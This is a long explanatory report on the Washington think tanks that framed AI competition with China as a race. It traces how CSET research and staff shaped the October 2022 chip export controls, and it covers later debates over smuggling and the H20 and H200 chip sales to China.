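# The think tanks behind US hawkishness on China and AI

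## Which institutions made the case, and what do they mean by an AI race with China?

Over the past decade, a small group of policy organisations in Washington, D.C., has argued that the United States and China are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and that the US government must act to stay ahead. Seven organisations come up repeatedly: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), the Hudson Institute and the American Edge Project. People who treat China as a rival to hold back or outpace are usually called "China hawks", though some staff at these organisations reject the label.

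They all present AI development as a race between the United States and China that one side will win. Greg Allen, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, noted that both the Biden and the second Trump administrations had likened it to the space race with the Soviet Union. He put the 2026 AI spending of just five American companies at more than $450 billion, compared with about $326 billion, adjusted for inflation, for the whole Apollo programme. Jessica Kuntz (2024), however, complained in *Who’s Afraid of the PRC?* that Washington rarely spells out what it fears from a China equipped with AI, and Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, asked how real the race is.

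### What a think tank does

A think tank is a research organisation, usually a nonprofit, that studies public policy and tries to get officials to use its findings. Much of its work beyond publishing reports happens in meetings. Helen Toner, who became interim head of CSET in 2025, said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that her colleagues seek out the relevant policymakers, brief them and work with their teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment abroad, CSET staff asked officials how they would carry out the limits and whether they had the information they needed.

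Congressional committees also call think-tank staff as expert witnesses, and many of those witnesses are former officials. Allen spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before he joined CSIS. People also move from think tanks into government. CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions leaders, scholars and interns who have held or gone on to prominent posts at the Defense and State Departments, the White House and the CIA. People can therefore use a think tank to work out a policy before they have the power to enact it, or to wait for their party to return to office.

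Most of these organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which limits their lobbying. CNAS says it does no lobbying. FDD has a separate advocacy arm, FDD Action, under section 501(c)(4), which has looser limits. In June 2026 FDD Action organised a letter from more than 20 experts, former officials and advocates supporting five bills on AI exports (FDD Action, *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions*, 2026). CNAS and CSIS take no institutional positions, so the arguments they publish are those of the individual authors.

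### Chips, machines and export controls

Training and running large AI models takes an enormous amount of processing power, known as compute, most of it supplied by specialised chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. China's best-known alternative comes from Huawei. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, David Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He also cited an IFP estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Those figures come from supporters of restrictions, but Chinese executives describe the same shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

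The best-known chipmaking machines are lithography tools, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools needed for the most advanced chips. These tools are therefore a chokepoint, a necessary input with so few suppliers that withholding it stops production. SMIC, China's leading maker of processor chips, reportedly ordered an EUV tool in April 2018 and never received it. According to Allen, SMIC has been stuck for years at the "7 nanometre" generation of chips, which Huawei was already launching in 2018 with TSMC as the manufacturer. Feith says that finished chips give China compute now, while chipmaking equipment would let it produce its own later. He and Allen both consider the equipment more important to control.

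Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. In *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, a Hudson report, Nury Turkel describes the traditional method as two lists, one of sensitive goods and one of foreign organisations of concern. BIS's list of such organisations is the Entity List. The October 2022 controls departed from this method by restricting whole categories of chips and equipment, whether or not BIS had listed the buyer.

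The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without it, controls on American exports would achieve little, because buyers could order the same chips from a factory in Taiwan. The rule reaches widely because advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American machines or software. When the first Trump administration tightened the restrictions on Huawei in 2020, the company temporarily lost access to TSMC for its phone and AI chips.

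Forbidden buyers can get around these controls through diversion, in which smugglers, shell companies or firms in third countries pass them the chips. A Chinese company can also rent time over the internet on chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia or Virginia, which requires no shipment.

### The race framing from 2017 to 2021

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the technological contest to the space race. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones, an early use of the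 race framing against regulation. Defense Secretary Mark Esper used the same framing in 2019 to urge technology companies to work with the military. In a presidential debate that year, Andrew Yang warned that the country was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China" (Foreign Policy, 2019). In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, said the United States was insufficiently prepared and asked for more research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

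### The seven organisations

Georgetown University set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in January 2019. CSET describes its work as nonpartisan, and its staff include data scientists and China specialists. They were writing about chip export controls by 2020, and some of their colleagues later helped shape the October 2022 rule. Toner says that most of her team is not "AGI-pilled", meaning they do not base their work on the expectation that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) will arrive soon.

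Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, who both held senior posts under Democratic presidents, founded CNAS in 2007. It calls itself bipartisan and employs 45 to 50 people, many with a background in defence or diplomacy. Its recent work on chips favours denying them to China. CNAS (2026) warned that selling Nvidia's H200 chip there would erode American AI's main advantage over Chinese AI.

CSIS, founded in 1962, is much older and has a centrist reputation. Its staff, many of them former officials, cover most of foreign policy. They do not share a single position on AI. Allen defends denying China chips and equipment, while his colleague Aalok Mehta has argued against the idea that American state laws are holding AI back.

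IFP is the newest of the research institutes. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched it in January 2022 to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress (Stapp and Watney, 2022, *Progress is a policy choice*). It describes itself as nonpartisan, and it works on drug trials, research grants and immigration as well as China. It contributes to the China debate mostly through calculations. In one, which *IFP Update* (Institute for Progress, 2026) reproduces from *Foreign Affairs*, the United States has more than ten times China's compute in 2026 if it exports no advanced chips there. If it sells H200s to China aggressively, its lead is far smaller, and in some scenarios it has no lead.

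These institutes also share people. Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology policy, has been a fellow at CNAS and kept an adjunct post there, according to *Timothy Fist*, a profile published by MATS, a research training programme. Agreement between IFP and CNAS on chips is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had reached their views separately.

FDD began shortly after September 11, 2001. It calls itself nonpartisan and draws its staff from government, intelligence, the military and journalism. It is better known for its campaign against the Iran nuclear deal. It wants tight controls on China and favors exporting AI to close allies on strict security terms.

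The Hudson Institute is a conservative think tank that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn founded in 1961. Feith, a former National Security Council official, and Michael Sobolik make its case for denying China computing power, but Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at Hudson, thinks that policy has lost much of its value.

The American Edge Project, which launched in 2020, is an advocacy group, although its reports can make it look like a think tank. It is a coalition of about two dozen organisations, and Axios' *New ad on the AI race* (2025) noted that it has received millions of dollars from Meta, Facebook's parent company. One report's recommendations include avoiding burdensome regulation and bringing antitrust cases only on clear evidence of harm to consumers, according to Florida Politics' *American Edge Project warns U.S. could be slipping in global leadership*.

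### Three claims under one word

People who speak of an AI race may mean any of three things by it.

Some mean that the United States must deny China advanced chips, because compute is where the American lead is largest and China cannot yet make up the shortfall at home. Each chip or machine sold to China therefore narrows the lead. Allen thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been in China without the Biden administration's controls. Michael Sobolik's *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* states the policy bluntly in its title. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has also called for tighter controls.

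Others define winning as selling American technology everywhere. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* takes a similar view, arguing that the technology with the most developers and users tends to win. Sacks, Nvidia and Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) extend the argument to sales to China itself.

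The American Edge Project claims that regulating AI at home would hand China the lead. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, has said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that made the same argument against a California safety bill in 2024. In CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* (December 2025), Mehta found little evidence that state laws were significantly affecting the pace of AI development. He would accept a single federal standard in their place, but he objects to attacking the state laws before one exists because he expects that to deepen public distrust and slow the adoption of AI.

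| Claim | Support among the seven | Support elsewhere | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny China advanced chips | Authors at CNAS, CSIS, IFP, FDD and Hudson | Anthropic | Nvidia, Sacks, Brookings; in part, Hsu at Hudson |
| Win by selling American technology everywhere | Authors at FDD and Hudson, but not for sales to China | Sacks, Nvidia, America First Policy Institute | Feith, where the buyer is China |
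| Regulation at home would hand China the lead | American Edge Project | Andreessen Horowitz | Mehta at CSIS |

CSET is hard to place in any one row because its staff studied chip controls early, but Toner describes its job as supplying evidence to policymakers.

Sacks argues that selling a chip to a Chinese company keeps a customer from Huawei, while Feith argues that it arms a competitor. Their dispute reflects a deeper disagreement about where the race ends. According to Transformer, important figures in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might be close and that the first country to reach it could keep its advantage permanently. If so, delaying a rival matters more than lost sales. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, and if they are right, market share matters more. Jason Hsu starts from a similar position in *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground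 in the AI Race*. He argues that the contest has moved from training the best model to putting AI to work in factories, offices and armies, where electricity and data centres matter more than any one chip. He would keep controls on very large computing clusters and on military uses.

Analysts also disagree about whether export controls push China to build its own chips faster. The Brookings commentary says they do. Allen gives evidence on both sides. China came to dominate solar cells, where the United States applied no controls, which suggests that free trade would not have kept it dependent. But he also reports that American action against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 alarmed Beijing. In 2019, before any significant control applied to it, the memory-chip maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology. Allen concludes that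 controls increased China's desire for independence, but not necessarily its ability to achieve it. That seems right, though it leaves open how much difference the added desire will make over ten or twenty years.

The common compromise is to export to friendly countries but not to China. In 2024, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in both Trump administrations, was already recommending both export restrictions and export promotion. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) proposes giving priority to close allies such as Israel, Japan and South Korea, checking how buyers screen Chinese investment, and requiring disclosure from any participating firm in which an owner controlled by an adversary holds at least 10 percent.

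This works for Japan but is much harder to apply to Malaysia or the Gulf states, which are large potential customers and also possible routes for diverting chips to China. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 tried to address this by sorting countries into tiers and capping chip shipments to most of them. Turkel, a critic of Beijing, objected that only 18 countries escaped the tighter limits and that the rest might turn to Huawei. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May without formally replacing it. According to Feith, the lack of enforcement appears to have let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore buy advanced Nvidia chips that their parent companies could not buy at home.

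## How did think-tank reports and staff shape the 2022 chip controls?

The chip controls of 7 October 2022 are the clearest case of a think tank's proposals becoming China policy. CSET's researchers had published arguments for much of what the rule contained, and several of them worked in the White House while the Biden administration was preparing it. But the rule went well beyond their papers, which had recommended letting China keep buying most American chips.

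### The chokepoint argument

CSET's case starts with the economics of chip factories. Smaller transistors make computing faster and cheaper, but each new generation of factory costs more, and most companies have stopped making the most advanced chips. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies making or planning chips at 180 nanometres or below, the leading size in 1999, and only three at 5 nanometres, the leading size in 2020. A leading factory cost more than $10 billion, and the world could support only a handful, so a subsidised Chinese factory that caught up would displace an American, Taiwanese or South Korean one.

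Machines make up as much as 80 percent of the cost of a chip factory. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90 percent of the market for them, according to a 2016 US government report that Khan and Flynn cite. China produced about 2 percent, by CSET's count. Beijing's subsidies were doing little to close this gap. Of the first $12.7 billion one state fund spent, 8 percent went to equipment and materials, while 65 percent went to chip factories that China could equip only with imported machines.

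Khan and Flynn therefore wanted the three countries to stop selling China the lithography tools that print features of 45 nanometres or less, and then other equipment that those countries dominated. The three governments already required licences for many of these tools but usually granted them. They argued that without the tools, China would have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies while still selling to ordinary businesses. They expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because demand for chips would stay the same and companies elsewhere would build the factories that China could not.

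Khan and Flynn also argued on practical grounds for continuing to sell the chips, because Chinese companies that could not buy foreign chips would order from Chinese factories and so help pay for those factories to improve. They added in a note that chip controls might be inadvisable until strict equipment controls had limited what China could make.

### The 2020 projection

To estimate the effect, Khan and Flynn used May 2019 industry data on chip factories and measured capacity in two ways. The first counts the wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, that a country's companies can process in a month. Chinese companies had 15.2 percent of world capacity on this measure. The second counts the transistors on those wafers, which gives more weight to advanced factories because they pack transistors more densely. Chinese companies had 3.0 percent on this "quality-adjusted" measure.

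Khan and Flynn then removed all Chinese-owned capacity at 45 nanometres and below from their calculation. China's share of wafers fell by less than a third, to 10.6 percent, because most of its factories made older chips. Its share of transistors fell to 0.2 percent, because the few advanced plants had made nearly all of China's transistors. In a note, they also calculated a milder version that counts every factory in China and keeps the foreign-owned ones.

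| What the estimate covers | Share of wafers, before and after | Share of transistors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned factories | 15.2% to 10.6% | 3.0% to 0.2% |
| All factories in China, with foreign-owned ones exempt | 22.6% to 18.0% | 6.1% to 3.3% |

The 0.2 percent figure holds only if China loses all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below, including the machines it had already bought. Khan and Flynn expected those machines to wear out gradually, since foreign suppliers would stop repairing them and Chinese companies could not maintain them alone. Their precedent was the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, which halted work at a new $6 billion factory after the United States restricted exports to it in 2018 and American and Dutch equipment suppliers withdrew their staff. But Fujian Jinhua was still installing its machines at the time, so its failure is weak evidence of what would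 happen to an established plant with trained engineers and a store of spare parts.

Khan was soon more cautious. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), he called the 45-nanometre limit the boldest option but expected it to be only moderately effective in the near term, because SMIC already had substantial capacity there. He described the loss of existing machines as the more speculative part of the argument. He thought limits at 28 or 16 nanometres would be more durable. Under a 16-nanometre limit, the best chips China could still make would be about five times as costly to use as 5-nanometre ones. Equipment makers would lose a Chinese market of about $1.1 billion a year, compared with $9.6 billion under the 45-nanometre limit. The fall to 0.2 percent is best read as the most extreme outcome CSET thought possible.

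Khan argued that governments should first slow China's construction of chip factories by withholding equipment, materials and some design software. If that failed, they could try to hold back Chinese chip design. Once China depended on imported chips, they should restrict those chips, but only for dangerous uses and users. He wanted a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse a licence unless there is a special reason to grant it, because they typically approved licences under case-by-case review. He also wanted allies to act together, since broad controls imposed by America alone would drive customers to foreign suppliers.

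His paper briefly proposed that the United States and its allies track sales of the leading AI chips and, if necessary, block buyers who used them for military purposes or developed AI unsafely. He called the foreign direct product rule the "simplest and most powerful" way to do this. He was emphatic that sales of chips for civilian use in general should continue. He argued that private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year that Beijing spent on subsidies, and that a broad ban could do the American industry irreparable harm.

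The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence reached a similar position on equipment in its final report of March 2021. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the commission wanted Washington, Tokyo and The Hague to adopt presumptive denial for advanced chipmaking tools. It also wanted a formal policy of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, sat on the commission, so its endorsement was not entirely separate from CSET's.

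### From CSET to the White House

Matheny, who had earlier run IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funding body, took three White House posts in 2021, according to CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*. He became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, a deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the technology coordinator at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Together, these posts let him oversee technology policy across the science office and the NSC.

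Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and CSET fellow, was a director for technology and national security there before becoming the White House's special adviser on AI, according to Allen's introduction of him in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Khan, a patent lawyer with two physics degrees, also joined the NSC as a director for technology. Chris McGuire, by contrast, was a career civil servant whom the State Department had lent to the commission as its director of research. He rose to be Chhabra's deputy.

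According to a September 2025 investigation by The Wire China, an online magazine, they were told during the presidential transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment, which was CSET's main proposal. The plan to cover AI chips as well extended this work. According to the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 history of Biden's China strategy, which draws on interviews with former officials, McGuire and Chhabra worked with the NSC's economics staff and led the assessments of which chokepoints would hold and which legal powers the government could use. Several of the officials who spoke to The Wire China called Chhabra a key architect of the policy, who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments.

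By the summer of 2021, the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, and the NSC's cabinet-level committee had approved it. The staff had a first plan for the controls by the end of that year. At a Christmas party, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, reportedly asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States then used the foreign direct product rule against Russia in February 2022, months before it used the rule as broadly against China.

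A dispute inside the administration caused the delay. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments wanted strict limits. The Treasury objected most, with support from Commerce and the US Trade Representative. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations. Nvidia and other chipmakers also lobbied against the plan.

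The Treasury's case overlaps with CSET's. Khan and Flynn had also wanted China to keep buying foreign chips, so that Chinese factories would not gain the business. The two sides differed over whether China could build a substitute if America cut it off. CSET's research mattered directly to that question. According to the Carnegie Endowment, work by CSET and the commission showed that China would find this very hard, above all because it lacked the expertise to build the machines.

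Biden sided with the NSC. The Wire China dates his approval to early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands then dragged on. In August, China fired missiles around Taiwan in response to a visit by Speaker Nancy Pelosi. One official told Carnegie's researchers that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Nvidia was also about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire it. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The full rule followed six weeks later.

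### What the rule did, and how Allen explained it

In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was restricting China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". Allen, writing within days, thought the purpose was much broader. He called the policy "strangling with an intent to kill" in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which became one of the best-known readings of the rule.

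Allen wrote partly to answer critics of the August restrictions on Nvidia. They had pointed out that banning American AI chips would hand customers to Chinese designers, who had struggled to win any. He thought their reasoning was sound, and it was close to the reason Khan and Flynn had given for selling chips. In his view the full rule met the objection by closing the other routes at the same time, through four connected restrictions:

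- **AI chips.** Sellers needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, for any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Both conditions had to apply, so powerful chips for game consoles stayed on sale.
- **Chip design.** Factories anywhere that relied on American software or machines could no longer make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.
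- **Chip manufacturing.** The rule restricted equipment for processors at about 16 nanometres and below, with separate limits for two kinds of memory chip. Chinese factories already working at those levels also lost access to many older American tools.
- **Equipment parts.** Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking machines could not buy American components for them.

Another provision barred American citizens and green card holders from helping with the restricted work.

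| Subject | CSET papers, 2020 and 2021 | Rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presumption of denial at 45 nm; by 2021, preferably 28 or 16 nm | Presumption of denial at about 16 nm for processors |
| Advanced AI chips | Track sales; block military and other dangerous users | Presumption of denial for every buyer in China |
| Other chips for commercial use | Keep selling | Sales largely continued, except to blacklisted firms |
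| Order of steps | Equipment first, chips later | Both at once |
| Allies | Act together | United States acted first and alone |

The equipment provisions follow CSET's advice closely. The match at 16 nanometres is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because chipmakers adopted a new transistor design at about that size and any engineer might have drawn the line there. The administration acted without allies, which was not the course Khan preferred, but it used one of his arguments. He had written that by controlling its own technology the United States would put "skin in the game" and invite Dutch and Japanese cooperation. In October 2022 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, used the same phrase to defend acting alone. By the end of January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to follow.

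The largest departure was the ban on selling advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. Allen traced it to the failure of narrower controls. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers. The university obtained them through shell companies and kept using them to build world-leading machines. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the army access to commercial technology, made it even harder to tell acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones. This is a serious objection to the CSET papers, because their plan to supply businesses but not the army depends on telling the two apart.

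The NSC staff also believed that AI systems improve steeply as computing power grows, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. They worried, too, that China could link enough older chips together to match newer ones. They therefore thought that staying two generations ahead, as the commission had recommended, was not enough. Sullivan abandoned that standard in a speech on 16 September 2022, reproduced in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". By then, the former CSET staff in government had gone further than CSET's publications.

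Allen approved of the policy but saw gaps in it. The rule did not reach Chinese-owned companies in third countries, which could buy surplus chips for their data centres abroad and smuggle them home. Leading Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon were still not on the Entity List. BIS had a much harder job and little new money to do it. Other institutes also defended the rule. CNAS hosted Estevez on 27 October for *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). In December, CNAS's technology director, Rasser, and a CSET fellow, Wolf, judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right.

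### Other explanations for the rule

The best rival explanation is that Biden's officials were finishing what the first Trump administration had begun. Trump's officials used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, blacklisted SMIC, and pressed the Dutch government to keep EUV tools out of China. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan said that Trump's officials "pioneered" this kind of restriction and that his own team built it into a full strategy.

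CSET was learning from these measures as well as offering advice. Khan's first memo on chip chokepoints dates from December 2019, the year the Dutch declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV tool. He and Flynn praised that decision as a start on their own approach. In 2021 Khan cited TSMC's compliance with the Huawei rule as proof that the method worked. McGuire gives a similar account, in which the researchers saw the chokepoint and the Trump administration showed that the government had the legal tools to use it.

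This weakens any claim that CSET invented the policy, but it does not fully explain the 2022 controls. Trump's measures mostly targeted named companies, and *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2022) reported that observers saw them as "aggressive but scattershot". Allen called the first Huawei controls, in 2019, "a humbling experience", because suppliers kept selling from outside the United States and the controls did far less damage than officials had expected. A rule for a whole country needed people who knew which machines mattered, who made them and how buyers might get round a threshold. CSET and the commission had trained several such people.

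Intelligence on China's armed forces also played a part. An October 2022 account in the NZ Herald traced the plan to reports that China was using supercomputers and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to attack American encryption. Those reports may well have persuaded the Pentagon and strengthened the case for acting quickly. They do not explain the form of the rule, and work on equipment controls had started during the transition. Khan and Flynn had already listed hypersonic weapons and cryptography among the dangers in 2020. The Taiwan crisis also came too late to explain anything except the timing.

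Sullivan's influence is harder to separate from CSET's, because he backed the plan and former CSET researchers worked on his staff. He has said that even before ChatGPT he was convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that computing power was central to it, but it is unknown how far his staff had convinced him. Biden was less involved in the details. Former officials recall him asking for controls made with "a scalpel", though on competition with China more broadly he told his team to "go for the jugular". His decision mattered most when the Treasury and Commerce departments objected. A president less sympathetic to the controls could have accepted their argument for keeping China dependent on American chips, and found support for it in Khan's own papers.

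Much of the evidence for CSET's importance comes from people close to the policy. Allen named CSET and the commission as the two most influential outside institutions, but he supports the controls. His 2022 report also received funding from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt. Testimony from the more reluctant departments is more useful for this reason. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and that the NSC team had stretched the existing law as far as it would go.

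## What have the think tanks argued since 2023, and did Washington follow?

After the October 2022 rule took effect, the think tanks focused on its gaps, and later on the Trump administration's decisions to allow some advanced chip sales to China. The fullest account of the thinking behind this work is *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official who works at CNAS. Scharre describes the AI contest as one over data, computing power, talent and institutions.

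He thinks people overrate China's advantage in data, because a big user base matters more than a big population and American platforms have users across the world. China trains many AI researchers, but many of the best have gone to American universities and stayed, so he wants the United States to keep attracting them. He uses "institutions" to mean the armies, agencies and companies that have to put AI to use. He points out that Britain led early in flying aircraft from ships but fell behind the American and Japanese navies, which made better use of the same technology.

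Scharre considers compute the strongest lever because advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and a government can stop a shipment. Code and data are harder to control because they cross borders in seconds, as are researchers, who can emigrate. Scharre also warns against neglecting safety in order to win. Armed forces that fear falling behind may field AI systems before testing them properly, and the resulting accidents could start or widen a war. The export-control papers that followed rarely address this warning.

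### Counting smuggled chips

Compute is a useful lever only if the chips stay out of China. CNAS (October 2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled AI chips that year, or perhaps a few thousand. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

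Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Grunewald and Fist built a probabilistic model of two smuggling routes. Smugglers may use shell companies to buy small batches from resellers in third countries, or they may set up a working cloud company abroad, order in bulk from server makers and send part of the order on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range, based where possible on press investigations, and ran the model many times with different values. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

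CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. That range covers anything from a minor problem to a serious failure of the controls. Later evidence makes the bottom of the range look unlikely. Epoch AI, a research group, added up allegations of diverted or missing chips through the end of 2025. The total was equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself. Courts have not tested most of those allegations. Epoch also estimated the size of the resale market separately, but that estimate uses parts of the CNAS model, so the two groups' figures are not fully independent.

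Grunewald and Fist blame weak enforcement. They calculate that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce export controls. They want chips that can prove which country they are in, rewards for whistleblowers and a 64 percent larger budget for BIS. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping firms.

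### The H20 and memory speed

Chinese companies could also buy capable chips legally. By 2025 the rules capped a chip's processing speed and its processing speed per unit of area, but not the speed of its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within those caps, with slow processing but fast memory.

Memory speed matters most for inference, the running of a finished model. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip must fetch the model's parameters, billions of stored numbers, from memory. The processor spends much of this time waiting, so faster memory helps more than faster arithmetic. Training involves far more arithmetic per fetch, so the H20 was poor at it. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress calculated that the H20 was about 20 percent faster at inference than the banned H100.

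The institute argued that inference had become central to AI development. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers use models to generate training data for other models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, which would more than double China's stock. A rule already barred chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain power. To stay below that limit, the three companies would have had to split their order among about 500 data centres. The institute concluded that BIS could stop the sale by writing to Nvidia.

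Shortly after the paper came out, Nvidia disclosed that the government had blocked the H20 on these grounds. Officials may have been about to act anyway, since the paper itself mentions reports that BIS might already have new H20 rules ready. The administration reversed the ban about three months later, in July 2025, and in September Beijing barred Chinese firms from buying Nvidia products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that has criticised the controls.

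### The H200 sum

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) explains the administration's reasoning that the sales would raise American chipmakers' market share while preserving the US hardware lead.

Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) appeared just before the announcement. Its researchers calculated that Chinese labs could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more, and they expected Beijing to pay part of the difference. They estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unlimited, depending mainly on Chinese demand.

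The rule that BIS issued on 13 January 2026 capped sales of each chip model to China at half the number that American customers had bought. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Janet Egan and James Sanders calculated that China could buy 850,000 H200s, since Nvidia had sold about two million, roughly 85 percent of them in the United States. A comparable AMD chip brought the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents.

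The Institute for Progress put China's own yearly output at 227,400 to 606,400 equivalents. The cap therefore came to:

- 900,000 ÷ 606,400 ≈ 1.5 years of Chinese output, at the high estimate
- 900,000 ÷ 227,400 ≈ 4 years, at the low estimate

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another research group, estimated about two years in its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. CNAS's own production estimate of 390,000 gives 2.3 years. These figures look alarming partly because China produces so few chips. Egan and Sanders note that if American compute keeps tripling each year while sales to China stay fixed, the American lead will still widen. Phillips-Robins and Tan would therefore base the rules on the two countries' total compute, whereas current policy tries to keep China's chips a generation behind.

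The January rule included a limit on memory speed, which the Institute for Progress had recommended during the H20 dispute, but BIS set the limit high enough for the H200 to pass.

Export records that Congress released in November 2026 show that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). That is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The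 Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

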